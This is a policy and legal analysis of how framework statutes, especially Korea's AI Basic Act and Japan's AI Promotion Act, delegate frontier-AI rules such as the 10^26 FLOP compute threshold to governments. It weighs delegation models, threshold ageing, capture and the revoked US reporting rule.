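# Framework statutes and the regulation of frontier AI risk: can delegated rules keep pace with AI?

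## How framework statutes divide AI rules between parliament and government

A framework statute sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves most binding detail to later rules. A government or agency writes those rules under powers the statute grants, and the binding ones are called delegated rules. Legislatures often use framework statutes in technical fields because a minister can then revise a list of chemicals or a safety limit without another vote in parliament. South Korea and Japan have both passed framework statutes on artificial intelligence. English translations call the Korean one either a "framework act" or a "basic act". Both terms translate the same Korean word, and "basic" is more literal, according to the translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown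 University.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because this set keeps changing, a law that puts duties on their developers cannot rely on a list of models. It needs a test that developers can apply to models that do not exist yet. Laws usually use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule.

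The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a large body of data. As a rule of thumb, training a model of a common design takes six operations per parameter for each token of data (a word or a fragment of one). A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold Korea uses. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) cites estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. These figures are totals for all of a model's training. They are easy to confuse with chip speeds, which are measured in operations per second, and *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes the Korean threshold in those terms.

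Lawmakers use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because computation is easy to count. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas capability tests require a trained model and people dispute their results. Large training runs also leave records of chips and electricity use that an inspector can check. A high threshold exempts small firms, which cannot afford such training runs.

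Any computation threshold lawmakers choose will have to be revisited, though, because training computation becomes a less accurate stand-in for danger over time. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Spending on chips also grows, so models that are no longer at the frontier can exceed it. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who also sits on Korea's presidential AI council, adds that the computation a model uses while answering now matters as much as its training, and thinks Korea should reconsider its threshold for that reason.

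### The Korean and Japanese acts

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry. The rest requires companies that develop AI or offer products built on it to tell users when a product runs on certain kinds of AI, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending and medical devices. Article 32, the frontier provision, covers any AI system whose cumulative training computation reaches "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree", in Park's translation. The company behind such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The statute leaves the number to the government, which set it at 10^26 FLOP in the enforcement decree and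 added two further conditions about the system's technology and its risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can order companies to correct or suspend violations, and fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, enacted in May 2025 and fully in force since 1 September of that year, requires the cabinet to adopt a Basic Plan for AI and sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters to steer policy. The government is also to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice, according to the Japanese Law Translation outline of the act. Only one of the 28 articles, Article 7, really addresses companies, and none carries a penalty, according to the law firm newsletter One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures.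 If a business does not, the government may issue guidance and advice and may publish information about the matter, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The act may change, since the second Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, commits the government to actively and constantly reviewing its AI rules, including the act, as One Asia Lawyers report.

The Korean and Japanese laws both contain little detail and leave a great deal to the executive, but only Korea's parliament delegated binding power. Korean officials can give developers new legal duties by changing a decree, whereas Japanese officials can revise their plans and guidelines without changing a developer's legal position. Evidence about how well one arrangement works may therefore be of little use in judging the other.

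### From statute to guideline

Korean law has five levels, according to *Korean Legislation System*, a guide from the Korea Legislation Research Institute. From highest to lowest, they are the constitution, acts of the National Assembly, presidential decrees, ministerial ordinances and the administrative rules of individual agencies. The Ministry of Government Legislation, which checks the government's drafts, says that a lower rule may not conflict with an act and that the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether one does. Four of these levels matter for Article 32.

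| Layer | Who can change it | Procedure | Pace so far under the AI Basic Act | Binds developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National Assembly | Committee review, plenary vote, promulgation | Nearly three and a half years from an early bill to passage | Yes |
| Presidential decree | President and cabinet, on an MSIT draft | Public notice, regulatory and legal review, cabinet approval, signature | Two to three months from formal notice | Yes, within the limits of the statute |
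| Ministerial notice | Minister of Science and ICT | MSIT takes comments on a draft, then issues it | MSIT was still taking comments seven months after the act took effect | Yes, on the industry's reading |
| Guideline | MSIT, with its agencies | Publication | First set came out on the day the act took effect | No |

The notice is the hardest layer to classify as binding or non-binding. KLRI describes administrative rules as internal guidelines for an agency's own work, which suggests that they should not bind anyone outside it. But Article 32 orders the minister to decide and announce how companies are to carry out their safety duties, so the statute itself requires this notice. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, calls the notice binding and the existing guidelines non-binding in its comment on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

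Companies still have reason to follow the guidelines, because the ministry that wrote them, MSIT, also enforces the act. A company that follows them can expect to avoid enforcement action, but it could still lose in court. Park argues that the guidelines rest on a misreading of the act's definition of who has duties, and that judges are free to interpret the definition differently.

Only parliament can change some parts of a framework statute, such as the ceiling on fines and the basic definitions. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, therefore divides its proposed changes to the Korean law by who could make them. It recommends that the National Assembly narrow the definition of "AI system" and that MSIT turn the law into balanced, practical rules through the decree.

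### Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25

Suppose the Korean government decides that models trained with a tenth of the compute set by the current threshold now carry serious risks. It wants to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. The steps it must take depend on where the threshold is written.

If the number were in the statute, the government would need a majority in the National Assembly to change it. It could introduce a bill itself after consulting other ministries, publishing the draft and completing regulatory and legal review. In practice, Korean ministries usually find a member of the Assembly to introduce the bill, which avoids some of those steps; Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6% of Korea's primary laws. The bill would then go through the science and ICT committee, the legislation and judiciary committee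 and the full Assembly, and the President could send it back within 15 days. How long this takes depends heavily on how contested the change is. Members introduced an AI bill in July 2021, the consolidated version lapsed in 2024 after objections from civic groups and the human rights commission, and the act passed only that December. Yet the Assembly amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's note *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Those amendments dealt largely with support for AI adoption and talent, which few people oppose. A new burden on developers would probably be harder to pass.

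The decree itself sets the number. To change it, MSIT would draft an amendment, consult other ministries and publish the text for comment. KLRI gives 20 days as the minimum for such notice, though the first AI decree had 40. Because a lower threshold imposes obligations, the draft would also need regulatory review, and the Ministry of Government Legislation would check that it fits the act. The State Council, which is Korea's cabinet, would then approve it, the Prime Minister and the responsible minister would countersign, and the President would sign, all without a vote in the National Assembly. The first decree went to formal notice on 12 November 2025 and took effect ten weeks later, and MSIT scheduled two months for a set of amendments in 2026. Those periods exclude drafting, but replacing one exponent would take little time. The new figure would bring in only systems that also meet the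 other two conditions.

A government could use the same procedure to raise the threshold to 10^27. Article 32 sets no minimum or maximum and does not require anyone to review the figure.

The decree sets the computation threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and a ministerial notice cannot override it. If the statute had left the number to a notice, the minister could change it without the cabinet or the President's signature. A notice can still affect which models reach the threshold, because MSIT's draft notice includes the rules for counting computation. According to BSA, the draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but lets companies leave out computation that did not materially improve performance. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would total 1.1 × 10^26,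 above the threshold, if the fine-tuning counts, but would fall below it otherwise.

A guideline would be quickest. As soon as the text was ready, MSIT could publish a new version recommending that developers follow the safety rules from 10^25 upwards. A developer at 3 × 10^25 could legally decline to follow them. Japan would be in roughly the same position. Its act as passed contains no compute threshold and no power to set a binding one, so the government could only put 10^25 in its guidelines and ask companies to cooperate. To make the threshold compulsory, it would have to go back to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

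### What people disagree about

There are roughly four positions on whether framework statutes let governments tighten the rules on frontier models as the models improve, or leave safety to officials who face pressure from industry and may be out of office after the next election.

Supporters of delegation want officials to be able to change thresholds, because models change within months and contested bills take years. Critics point out that a government can also use this power to weaken the rules. If it wants to please developers, it can raise a threshold, add conditions or never revise the rules, all without a vote. These critics tend to want a minimum in the statute itself.

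Others care most about predictability and would prefer a few clear rules that rarely change. BSA raises a version of this concern in its comment, warning that companies would build their documentation and incident reporting around requirements that MSIT might soon replace. Still others think the main problem is who writes the rules, not which layer of law contains them, because MSIT both regulates and promotes Korean AI. They would give the rule-making power to a regulator that deals only with frontier AI and has its own technical staff.

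Much of this depends on facts. If parliaments can amend an AI law within a few months when they need to, the case for delegation is much weaker. If governments have mostly used delegated powers to loosen rules, or have not used them, critics have good reason to want a statutory minimum. The case for fixed rules depends on how much a changing threshold burdens developers and how soon a fixed one stops covering the right models. A dedicated regulator is worth creating only if it would resist pressure better than a ministry does. Any delegated rule, whoever writes it, also has to survive a company's challenge in court.

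## The case for updating frontier AI rules by delegation

A law can stop working even if nobody amends it, because its effects change as the world changes. Political scientists call this drift. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) gives the example of the American tax treatment of "carried interest", which was originally meant to encourage investment in real estate but is now used by managers of private equity and venture capital funds to pay a lower tax rate on their fees.

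Supporters of delegation think drift is unusually fast in frontier AI. They favour adaptive regulation, which its designers expect to revise as evidence and technology change, and see a framework statute as a way to get it. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, defended Korea's AI Basic Act in roughly these terms two days before it took effect. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," Kim told reporters, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

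### Expertise against bias

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran gave the standard account of when a legislature should delegate. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), they compare the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details of a policy itself, which takes time and expertise it lacks, or give the job to an agency and lose some control over the result.

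In a simplified version of the model, the outcome of a policy is x = p + ω, where p is the rule and ω is the state of the world, meaning everything else that affects the outcome. Parliament wants an outcome of 0 and suffers a loss of x², so doubling the size of a miss quadruples the loss. When it legislates, it knows that ω has mean zero and variance σ², but not its actual value. Its best choice is p = 0, which gives an expected loss of σ².

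An agency can observe the state of the world, ω, but wants an outcome of b, where b is its bias relative to parliament. It sets policy p = b − ω, so the outcome is b whatever the value of ω, and parliament loses b². Parliament does better by delegating when b² is smaller than σ², the variance of ω.

For frontier AI, ω might be how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computation is, and b might be how much laxer a ministry wants the rules to be than parliament does. If σ² is 4 and b is 1, parliament loses 4 by writing the rule itself and only 1 by delegating. If b is 3, parliament would lose 9 by delegating, so it should write the rule itself even though it has to guess ω.

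Epstein and O'Halloran use this trade-off to explain why Congress delegates airline safety but writes tax law in great detail. Airline safety takes technical knowledge, and politicians get little credit when planes land safely but a lot of blame when one crashes. Congress and the executive also want much the same thing, and failures are easy to see. Tax law lets legislators hand out favours to organised groups, which they would rather do themselves. The theory predicts more delegation as a policy area becomes more complex and as the executive's aims come closer to the legislature's. In an earlier article, they add that when Congress can get information and revisit an agency's decisions, the minimum discretion it grants rises as future events become more uncertain. Frontier AI therefore looks like a good candidate for delegation, except on the condition about shared aims.

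Under the theory, delegation should have limits, and Congress has seldom delegated without them. Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 important American laws passed after 1947. On average, about 28% of a law's major provisions gave the executive some discretion. Congress usually attached conditions. Of the laws, 79% imposed requirements on how agencies make rules, 55% required reports, and half set time limits. Congress can also set a range, as when it let officials fix farm price supports only between 60% and 90% of a benchmark called parity. Korea's Article 32 gives the government more discretion than such a range would, because it sets no upper or lower limit for the compute threshold.

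### Adding drift to the model

The model above involves a single decision, but an AI law has to work for years. The following extension is an illustration and is not part of Epstein and O'Halloran's model. Suppose the right rule changes at random, with variance s² per year, and parliament sets the rule exactly right once every T years. The expected loss t years after a revision is s²t. It rises from zero to s²T before the next revision returns it to zero, so the average loss is s²T/2. If an agency adjusts the rule continuously instead, parliament's loss is b² throughout.

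Suppose s = 1 and b = 1, so that delegation gives parliament a loss of 1. If parliament revises the law every four years, a fixed rule gives it an average loss of 2, so delegation is better. If parliament revises the law every year, the fixed rule's average loss is only 0.5, and parliament should set the rule itself. The two losses are equal when the time between revisions, T, is two years, or 2b²/s² in general.

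The case for delegation therefore depends on how slowly parliament acts, which varies with the subject. With these numbers, delegation is better when legislation takes as long as Korea's AI act, which took nearly three and a half years, but parliament is better when it can act as quickly as it did on the largely uncontested amendments of December 2025. New duties for developers would probably take closer to three and a half years.

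The illustration also assumes that the agency uses its power to update the rule. If officials, like parliament, revise the rule only every T years, parliament bears both losses, b² + s² × T/2. With T = 4 the total is 3, compared with 2 if parliament writes the rule itself, so delegating to an agency that leaves the threshold alone is the worst of the three arrangements.

The case for delegation depends on change being both fast and hard to forecast. If everyone knew that the right threshold would fall by a certain factor each year, parliament could write that schedule into the statute.

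### Why legislators who disagree might still delegate

Callander and Krehbiel offer a separate argument that does not rely on expertise. In their model, everybody can see how the world has changed, but too many legislators can block a response. A median legislator proposes bills, and because the legislature works by supermajority, each bill needs the consent of two "pivots", one on either side of the median. They have in mind the US Senate, where a minority can hold up a bill by filibuster.

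For example, suppose the median legislator's ideal outcome is 0, the pivots' are −1 and +1, and the current law produces 0. A shock then moves the outcome to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Either way, one pivot has their ideal outcome and will block any repair. The left-hand pivot's expected loss after the shock is therefore 2, because the squared loss is 4 half the time and 0 the other half. If an agency that wants 0 can adjust the rule, the outcome stays at 0 and the left-hand pivot loses only 1. The right-hand pivot gains just as much, and the median's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.

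Legislators who could never agree on how to repair a law can agree in advance to let an agency do it. Callander and Krehbiel call the agency's freedom from legislative interference "a feature, and not a bug". Delegation could remove the effects of drift altogether, but in their model it rarely does, because the legislators who control the agenda use the prospect of drift to get a deal that is better for them and worse for the others.

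The bargain also depends on nobody knowing which way the shock will go. If the right-hand pivot knew that the outcome would drift to +1, they would lose nothing by waiting and 1 by delegating. Similarly, legislators who want light regulation, and who expect a fixed compute threshold to catch fewer dangerous models each year, can get what they want by doing nothing. The argument for delegation is weaker still in a parliament where one party can pass a bill by simple majority, since fewer people can block a fix to the statute.

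### How fast a compute threshold ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this drift by estimating how quickly the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. Models from different years have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), so the paper first used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale.

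Comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models helped separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. Models within a family share data and algorithms but differ in size, so differences in their capability mostly come from computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. Models at the frontier were gaining about 0.297 points a year beyond what their computation would predict. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation.

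At that rate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in about 15 months, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If a government lowered its threshold by the same factor over that period, the rule would cover the same level of capability as before.

The estimate is rough. The table shows how quickly a 10^26 threshold becomes outdated under different figures from Ho and colleagues.

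| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis of the estimate | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Computation needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | LLaMA 2 models only | 20 months | 6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Average of the three families | 15 months | 3 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | Average of the three families, following the best methods at each date | 13 months | 1 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | LLaMA 3.1 models only | 9 months | 3 × 10^23 |

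Ho and colleagues doubt the LLaMA 3.1 figure, and their full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. They also lack the data to say whether progress is as fast at 10^25 FLOP as for much smaller models. Some of this uncertainty strengthens the case for delegation. A parliament that wrote a sixfold annual reduction into its statute could be badly wrong in either direction within two years, whereas officials with delegated powers could correct the schedule as better estimates came in.

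At the central figure of a sixfold annual fall, the computation needed for a given capability would drop by a factor of more than 400 over the 41 months between Korea's early AI bill and the passage of its act. But it would drop by only about a quarter over the two months that MSIT scheduled for amending its decree in 2026.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted in Willison (2025). A legislator who heard this could reasonably have set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and waited for the most advanced models to reach it.

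Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The data come from a December 2026 post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, about how developers might pace their progress. Many of the models used considerably less, and the figure includes training done after a model's initial training on text, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there notes that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore probably still catches some of the biggest training runs but misses models that were at the frontier when they came out.

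Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. In Kaplan's view, computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and synthetic data, and the amount used in one training run is becoming a weaker guide to the resulting model. The same report notes that frontier laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26, as Korea does, and that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

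### Changing the measure as well as the number

If training computation is becoming a poor guide to capability, changing the computation threshold will help only for a while, and regulators may need to measure something else. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines one possible replacement, pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed developers use to set limits for themselves. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model.

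A limit based on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 机器之心 reports. Such a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, of their ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

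Pachocki and Kaplan were writing about voluntary limits, but a legislature would face the same problem. Any single measure it puts in a statute may stop tracking capability, and legislators cannot know in advance which measure will work better. This is the best argument for giving officials wide powers, and it goes further than the usual argument about thresholds. The Korean act does not give officials such wide powers, because Article 32 ties the duties to training computation. The government can lower the compute threshold, but it would probably need the National Assembly to extend the duties to a model that passes a capability test but falls below any sensible compute threshold.

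### Which way officials would move the rule

The evidence on ageing shows that a frontier threshold needs revising every year or two, but not that officials would revise it in the direction of safety. The delegation model cannot settle this because it squares the ministry's bias, so parliament's loss is 1 whether the ministry is too lax by 1 or too strict by 1.

Suppose instead that parliament counts a lax error as four times as bad as an equally large strict one. A ministry that is too lax by 1 now produces a loss of 4. With s = 1 as before, a fixed rule that drifts equally often in both directions produces an average loss of 1.25 × T, which is 5 when T is 4. Delegation still does slightly better in that case, but it now does so only if parliament updates its rule less often than once every 3.2 years, up from every 2 years. The break-even interval would be longer still if parliament made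 its own rule a little strict as a precaution. The case for delegating to a ministry that leans towards industry is therefore weaker if lax errors are the more dangerous kind, as most people who worry about frontier AI believe.

The model also measures loss against parliament's goals, whatever they are. Jie reports that MSIT describes the AI Basic Act as designed primarily to help the domestic AI sector grow, with baseline safeguards added. An official who followed that purpose faithfully might raise a threshold when it began to burden Korean firms. This could happen without anyone capturing the ministry, and the bias b could be close to zero. Bias can also change after an election, and Stephenson counts inconsistency over time among the costs of delegating to agencies.

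The technical evidence also doesn't dictate a direction, so an official could find a respectable reason to lower the threshold or to raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, and growing training budgets are a reason to raise it. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks made the second argument against a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the bill's 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks and Anthropic can both be right about the facts, because the same threshold can be too high to cover a capable model and too low to exempt a start-up.

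Parliament could in principle watch what officials do and step in. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a way of doing this that takes little effort, called "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for the groups that a rule affects to complain. It works for airlines partly because crashes are public. With frontier AI, developers watch the rules most closely and will complain quickly if a threshold is too low. If it is too high, the general public is at risk and may have no way of knowing until something goes wrong.

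## The case that delegation leaves safety to political discretion

Critics of delegation object that it makes safety depend on who holds office and who lobbies those officials. They can accept that frontier AI rules need frequent revision and still hold this view. Inaction, capture and coalitional drift can each create this dependence, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Powers that nobody has to use

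Inaction usually starts with a statute that says ministers "may" make rules, rather than that they must. A scandal creates pressure for a law, but ministers do not yet know what the rules should say, so parliament gives them a power to make rules later. Passing the law eases the pressure. Writing the rules would then take months of consultation and annoy the firms concerned, whereas leaving the power unused breaks no law. Parliament cannot easily make ministers act, because it votes only on the regulations they bring forward.

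Britain took a power of this kind over AI chatbots in 2026. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says the Online Safety Act 2023 did not cover chatbots that neither search the live internet nor let users share content. The government therefore added a clause to a policing bill letting a minister amend the 2023 act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The memorandum calls the power "discretionary" and defends it as faster, because ministers could act after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill.

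Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, wanted instead to create criminal offences for suppliers of dangerous chatbots. Officials had told her that they meant to narrow the clause's scope later and could not guarantee the final rules would cover generative AI. She told the Lords in March that the clause "creates powers but offers no promise of protection", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The minister asked for time to get the rules right and pointed out that peers could reject them. By April the government had offered to report on its progress by the end of the year, which Kidron dismissed as "process, not action", Hansard records.

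Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as passed, the minister "may" make the regulations. The only deadline is for the progress report, due by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations reach Parliament first. Another British act of the same year is stricter. According to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), it gives ministers powers to restrict children's access to online services and requires them to present the first regulations within 12 months of an initial progress statement. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and present the regulations within another six months.

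Parliaments can therefore reduce the risk of inaction by imposing a duty to make rules by a deadline. But that deadline covers only the first set of rules. A compute threshold needs revising every year or two, so a frontier AI statute would also need to require regular reviews of the threshold, which Korea's Article 32 does not do.

### Capture after public attention fades

Capture depends on an imbalance of interests. A frontier developer may gain or lose a great deal from how officials count training computation, while most people will never hear of the question. Politicians have reason to side with the public while a scandal is in the news, but the detailed rules come later, in consultations that few people outside the industry read. By then developers may be the only ones still commenting, and they also hold much of the technical information that officials need. If nearly every submission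 explains why a requirement is impractical, even honest officials will probably weaken it.

Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson, in an essay from the early 1980s, are harsher about legislators, whom they treat as pursuing their own interests. They argue that delegation can appeal to legislators because it lets them serve organised groups while an agency takes the blame.

*UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports some critics' worry that the British AI power will favour industry, because large technology companies will find it easier to lobby a few ministers than many members of Parliament. Nobody has yet measured this effect. Companies lobby legislatures too, and Epstein and O'Halloran's example of tax law shows legislators granting favours themselves. The argument against delegation holds only if ministries are easier to sway than parliaments, which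 is plausible for obscure technical rules but doesn't follow from the imbalance of interests alone.

The pressure also depends on what is at stake. Owen Bennett, who used to lead international online safety work at the British regulator Ofcom, told Yan that large technology companies treat online safety as a cost of doing business but fight much harder over competition rules, where more money is involved. If that is right, a frontier AI rule that could delay a model's release should attract heavier lobbying than a rule about paperwork.

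### Later governments with other aims

A delegated power belongs to an office, so whoever wins the next election gets it. The coalition that passed the law may have trusted its own ministers to use the power well, but it has no say over how their successors use it. In 1989, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to this problem, now called coalitional drift. They pointed out that a legislature can keep an agency responsive to politicians and still lose the policy it enacted, because the politicians change.

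The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025), evidence from a British research charity to the Scottish Parliament, warns that ministers "of a different political stripe" may use a power decades after parliament granted it. It also describes a case in which this happened after one year. The Illegal Migration Act 2023, passed under a Conservative government, imposed a duty to remove people who had entered the UK illegally and barred them from obtaining lawful immigration status. In 2024, after Labour took office, ministers used powers in the act to change the dates from which these provisions applied, which in effect lifted the ban on considering a large group's asylum claims. The 2023 Parliament had not voted for that outcome, whatever its merits.

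Legislators who foresee this can try to limit the agency's discretion in advance. Terry Moe's work on American agencies, summarised in adambrown.info's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, gives the example of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Labour groups were unsure who would control the agency later, so they burdened it from the start with awkward provisions meant to force it to act. Provisions that make an agency hard for hostile officials to stop may also make it hard for friendly officials to run.

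### Adding elections to the model

In the delegation model in the previous section, the agency's bias, b, stayed the same for as long as the law lasted. If the bias instead varies from one government to the next, with mean b and variance v, the loss to the parliament that passed the law is the average of the squared biases, b² + v.

The table compares this with a fixed rule that parliament corrects every four years. As before, the right rule drifts with a variance of 1 per year, so the fixed rule has an average loss of 2. Two parties spend equal time in office. A positive bias means that a government wants laxer rules than the original parliament did.

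| Biases of the two parties | b | v | Loss from delegating | Loss from the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Across the first three rows, delegation goes from clearly better to clearly worse as the parties move apart, even though the average bias stays at 1. With biases of −1 and 3, delegation is the better choice only if parliament would leave its own rule unchanged for more than ten years. In the last row, governments on average want exactly what parliament wanted, but delegation still does worse because a period of overly strict rules does not make up for a period of overly lax ones.

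Stephenson (2008) makes a similar argument about American presidents and voters. Even if presidents agree with the median voter on average, each president is usually to one side or the other, and the resulting policy swings leave voters worse off. Stephenson concludes that giving agencies some insulation from elected politicians can dampen these swings and so bring policy closer to what the majority wants.

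### The American reporting rule

The United States provides the clearest AI example. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Department of Commerce to collect information from developers of the most powerful AI models. Congress had not passed a law about such models, so the order relied on existing powers under the Defense Production Act, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) explains. The act is a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence.

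The Commerce Department first sent a mandatory survey to major developers and computing providers and received initial answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to notify the government every quarter if they were training models with more than 10^26 FLOP or acquiring very large computing clusters. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that November.

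President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Work on the proposed rule stopped that day, and companies no longer had to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Reports and recommendations that agencies had already finished were likely to stay in place. On 23 January, Trump issued a second order directing officials to look for earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) describes.

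Whether a statute could have prevented this, as critics of delegation would say, depends on the statute. The Defense Production Act is itself a statute, and revoking the order did not change it. Commerce stopped using the power for this purpose. The table shows what a new administration would have had to do under different arrangements.

| Basis for the reports | How a new administration could end them | Would developers still have a duty the next day? |
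|---|---|---|
| Executive order and proposed rule, as in January 2025 | Revoke the order and stop work on the rule | No |
| Final rule under an existing power | Repeal the rule, normally with reasons that a court can review | Yes, until the repeal takes effect |
| Statute that lets Commerce demand reports | Stop demanding them | No |
| Statute that requires developers to report | Get a repeal through Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | Yes, though officials might not enforce it |

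A final rule might not have lasted long either. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a rule that, among other things, restricted exports of the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The new administration scrapped it that May, 48 hours before companies would have had to comply, Kharon reports.

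A duty written into a statute would have been much harder to remove. Officials could still have ignored violations, but developers would have known that a later government might enforce the duty. The case is therefore strong evidence against leaving the duty itself to the executive. It is weaker evidence against Korea's arrangement, in which the statute imposes the duty and the government sets the threshold. To get the same result, a Korean government would have to raise the threshold until the duty covered nobody, and explain publicly why it had done so.

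### The complaint about skeleton bills

Many objections to framework statutes have nothing to do with safety. In November 2021 two committees of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, published parallel reports on "skeleton" bills. These bills contain so little policy that the regulations made under them determine how the law operates. One of the reports, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021), called this an exceptional shift of power from Parliament to ministers, in a passage that the Hansard Society quotes.

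The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021) accepts that Parliament would become congested without delegation. It objects to ministers using regulations for major policy choices, because Parliament has little control over them. Neither House can normally amend a regulation, so members must accept or reject it whole. They never debate most regulations, and debate the rest only once in each House. Between 1968 and the report's publication, governments lost six votes on regulations in the Lords. After the Lords delayed cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government commissioned a review of their powers, and later warned that it might act if they defied the Commons again.

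The committee also asked why skeleton bills are so common. Elizabeth Gardiner, who led the government's legislative drafters, said that ministers sometimes have practical or political reasons to bring a bill forward before they have worked out the detailed policy. The committee replied that such a bill is always premature. Korea's AI Basic Act is open to a similar criticism, because deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man defended it as a foundation for further discussion. Korean legislators also have less control than British ones over the rules that follow, because a presidential decree needs no vote in the National Assembly.

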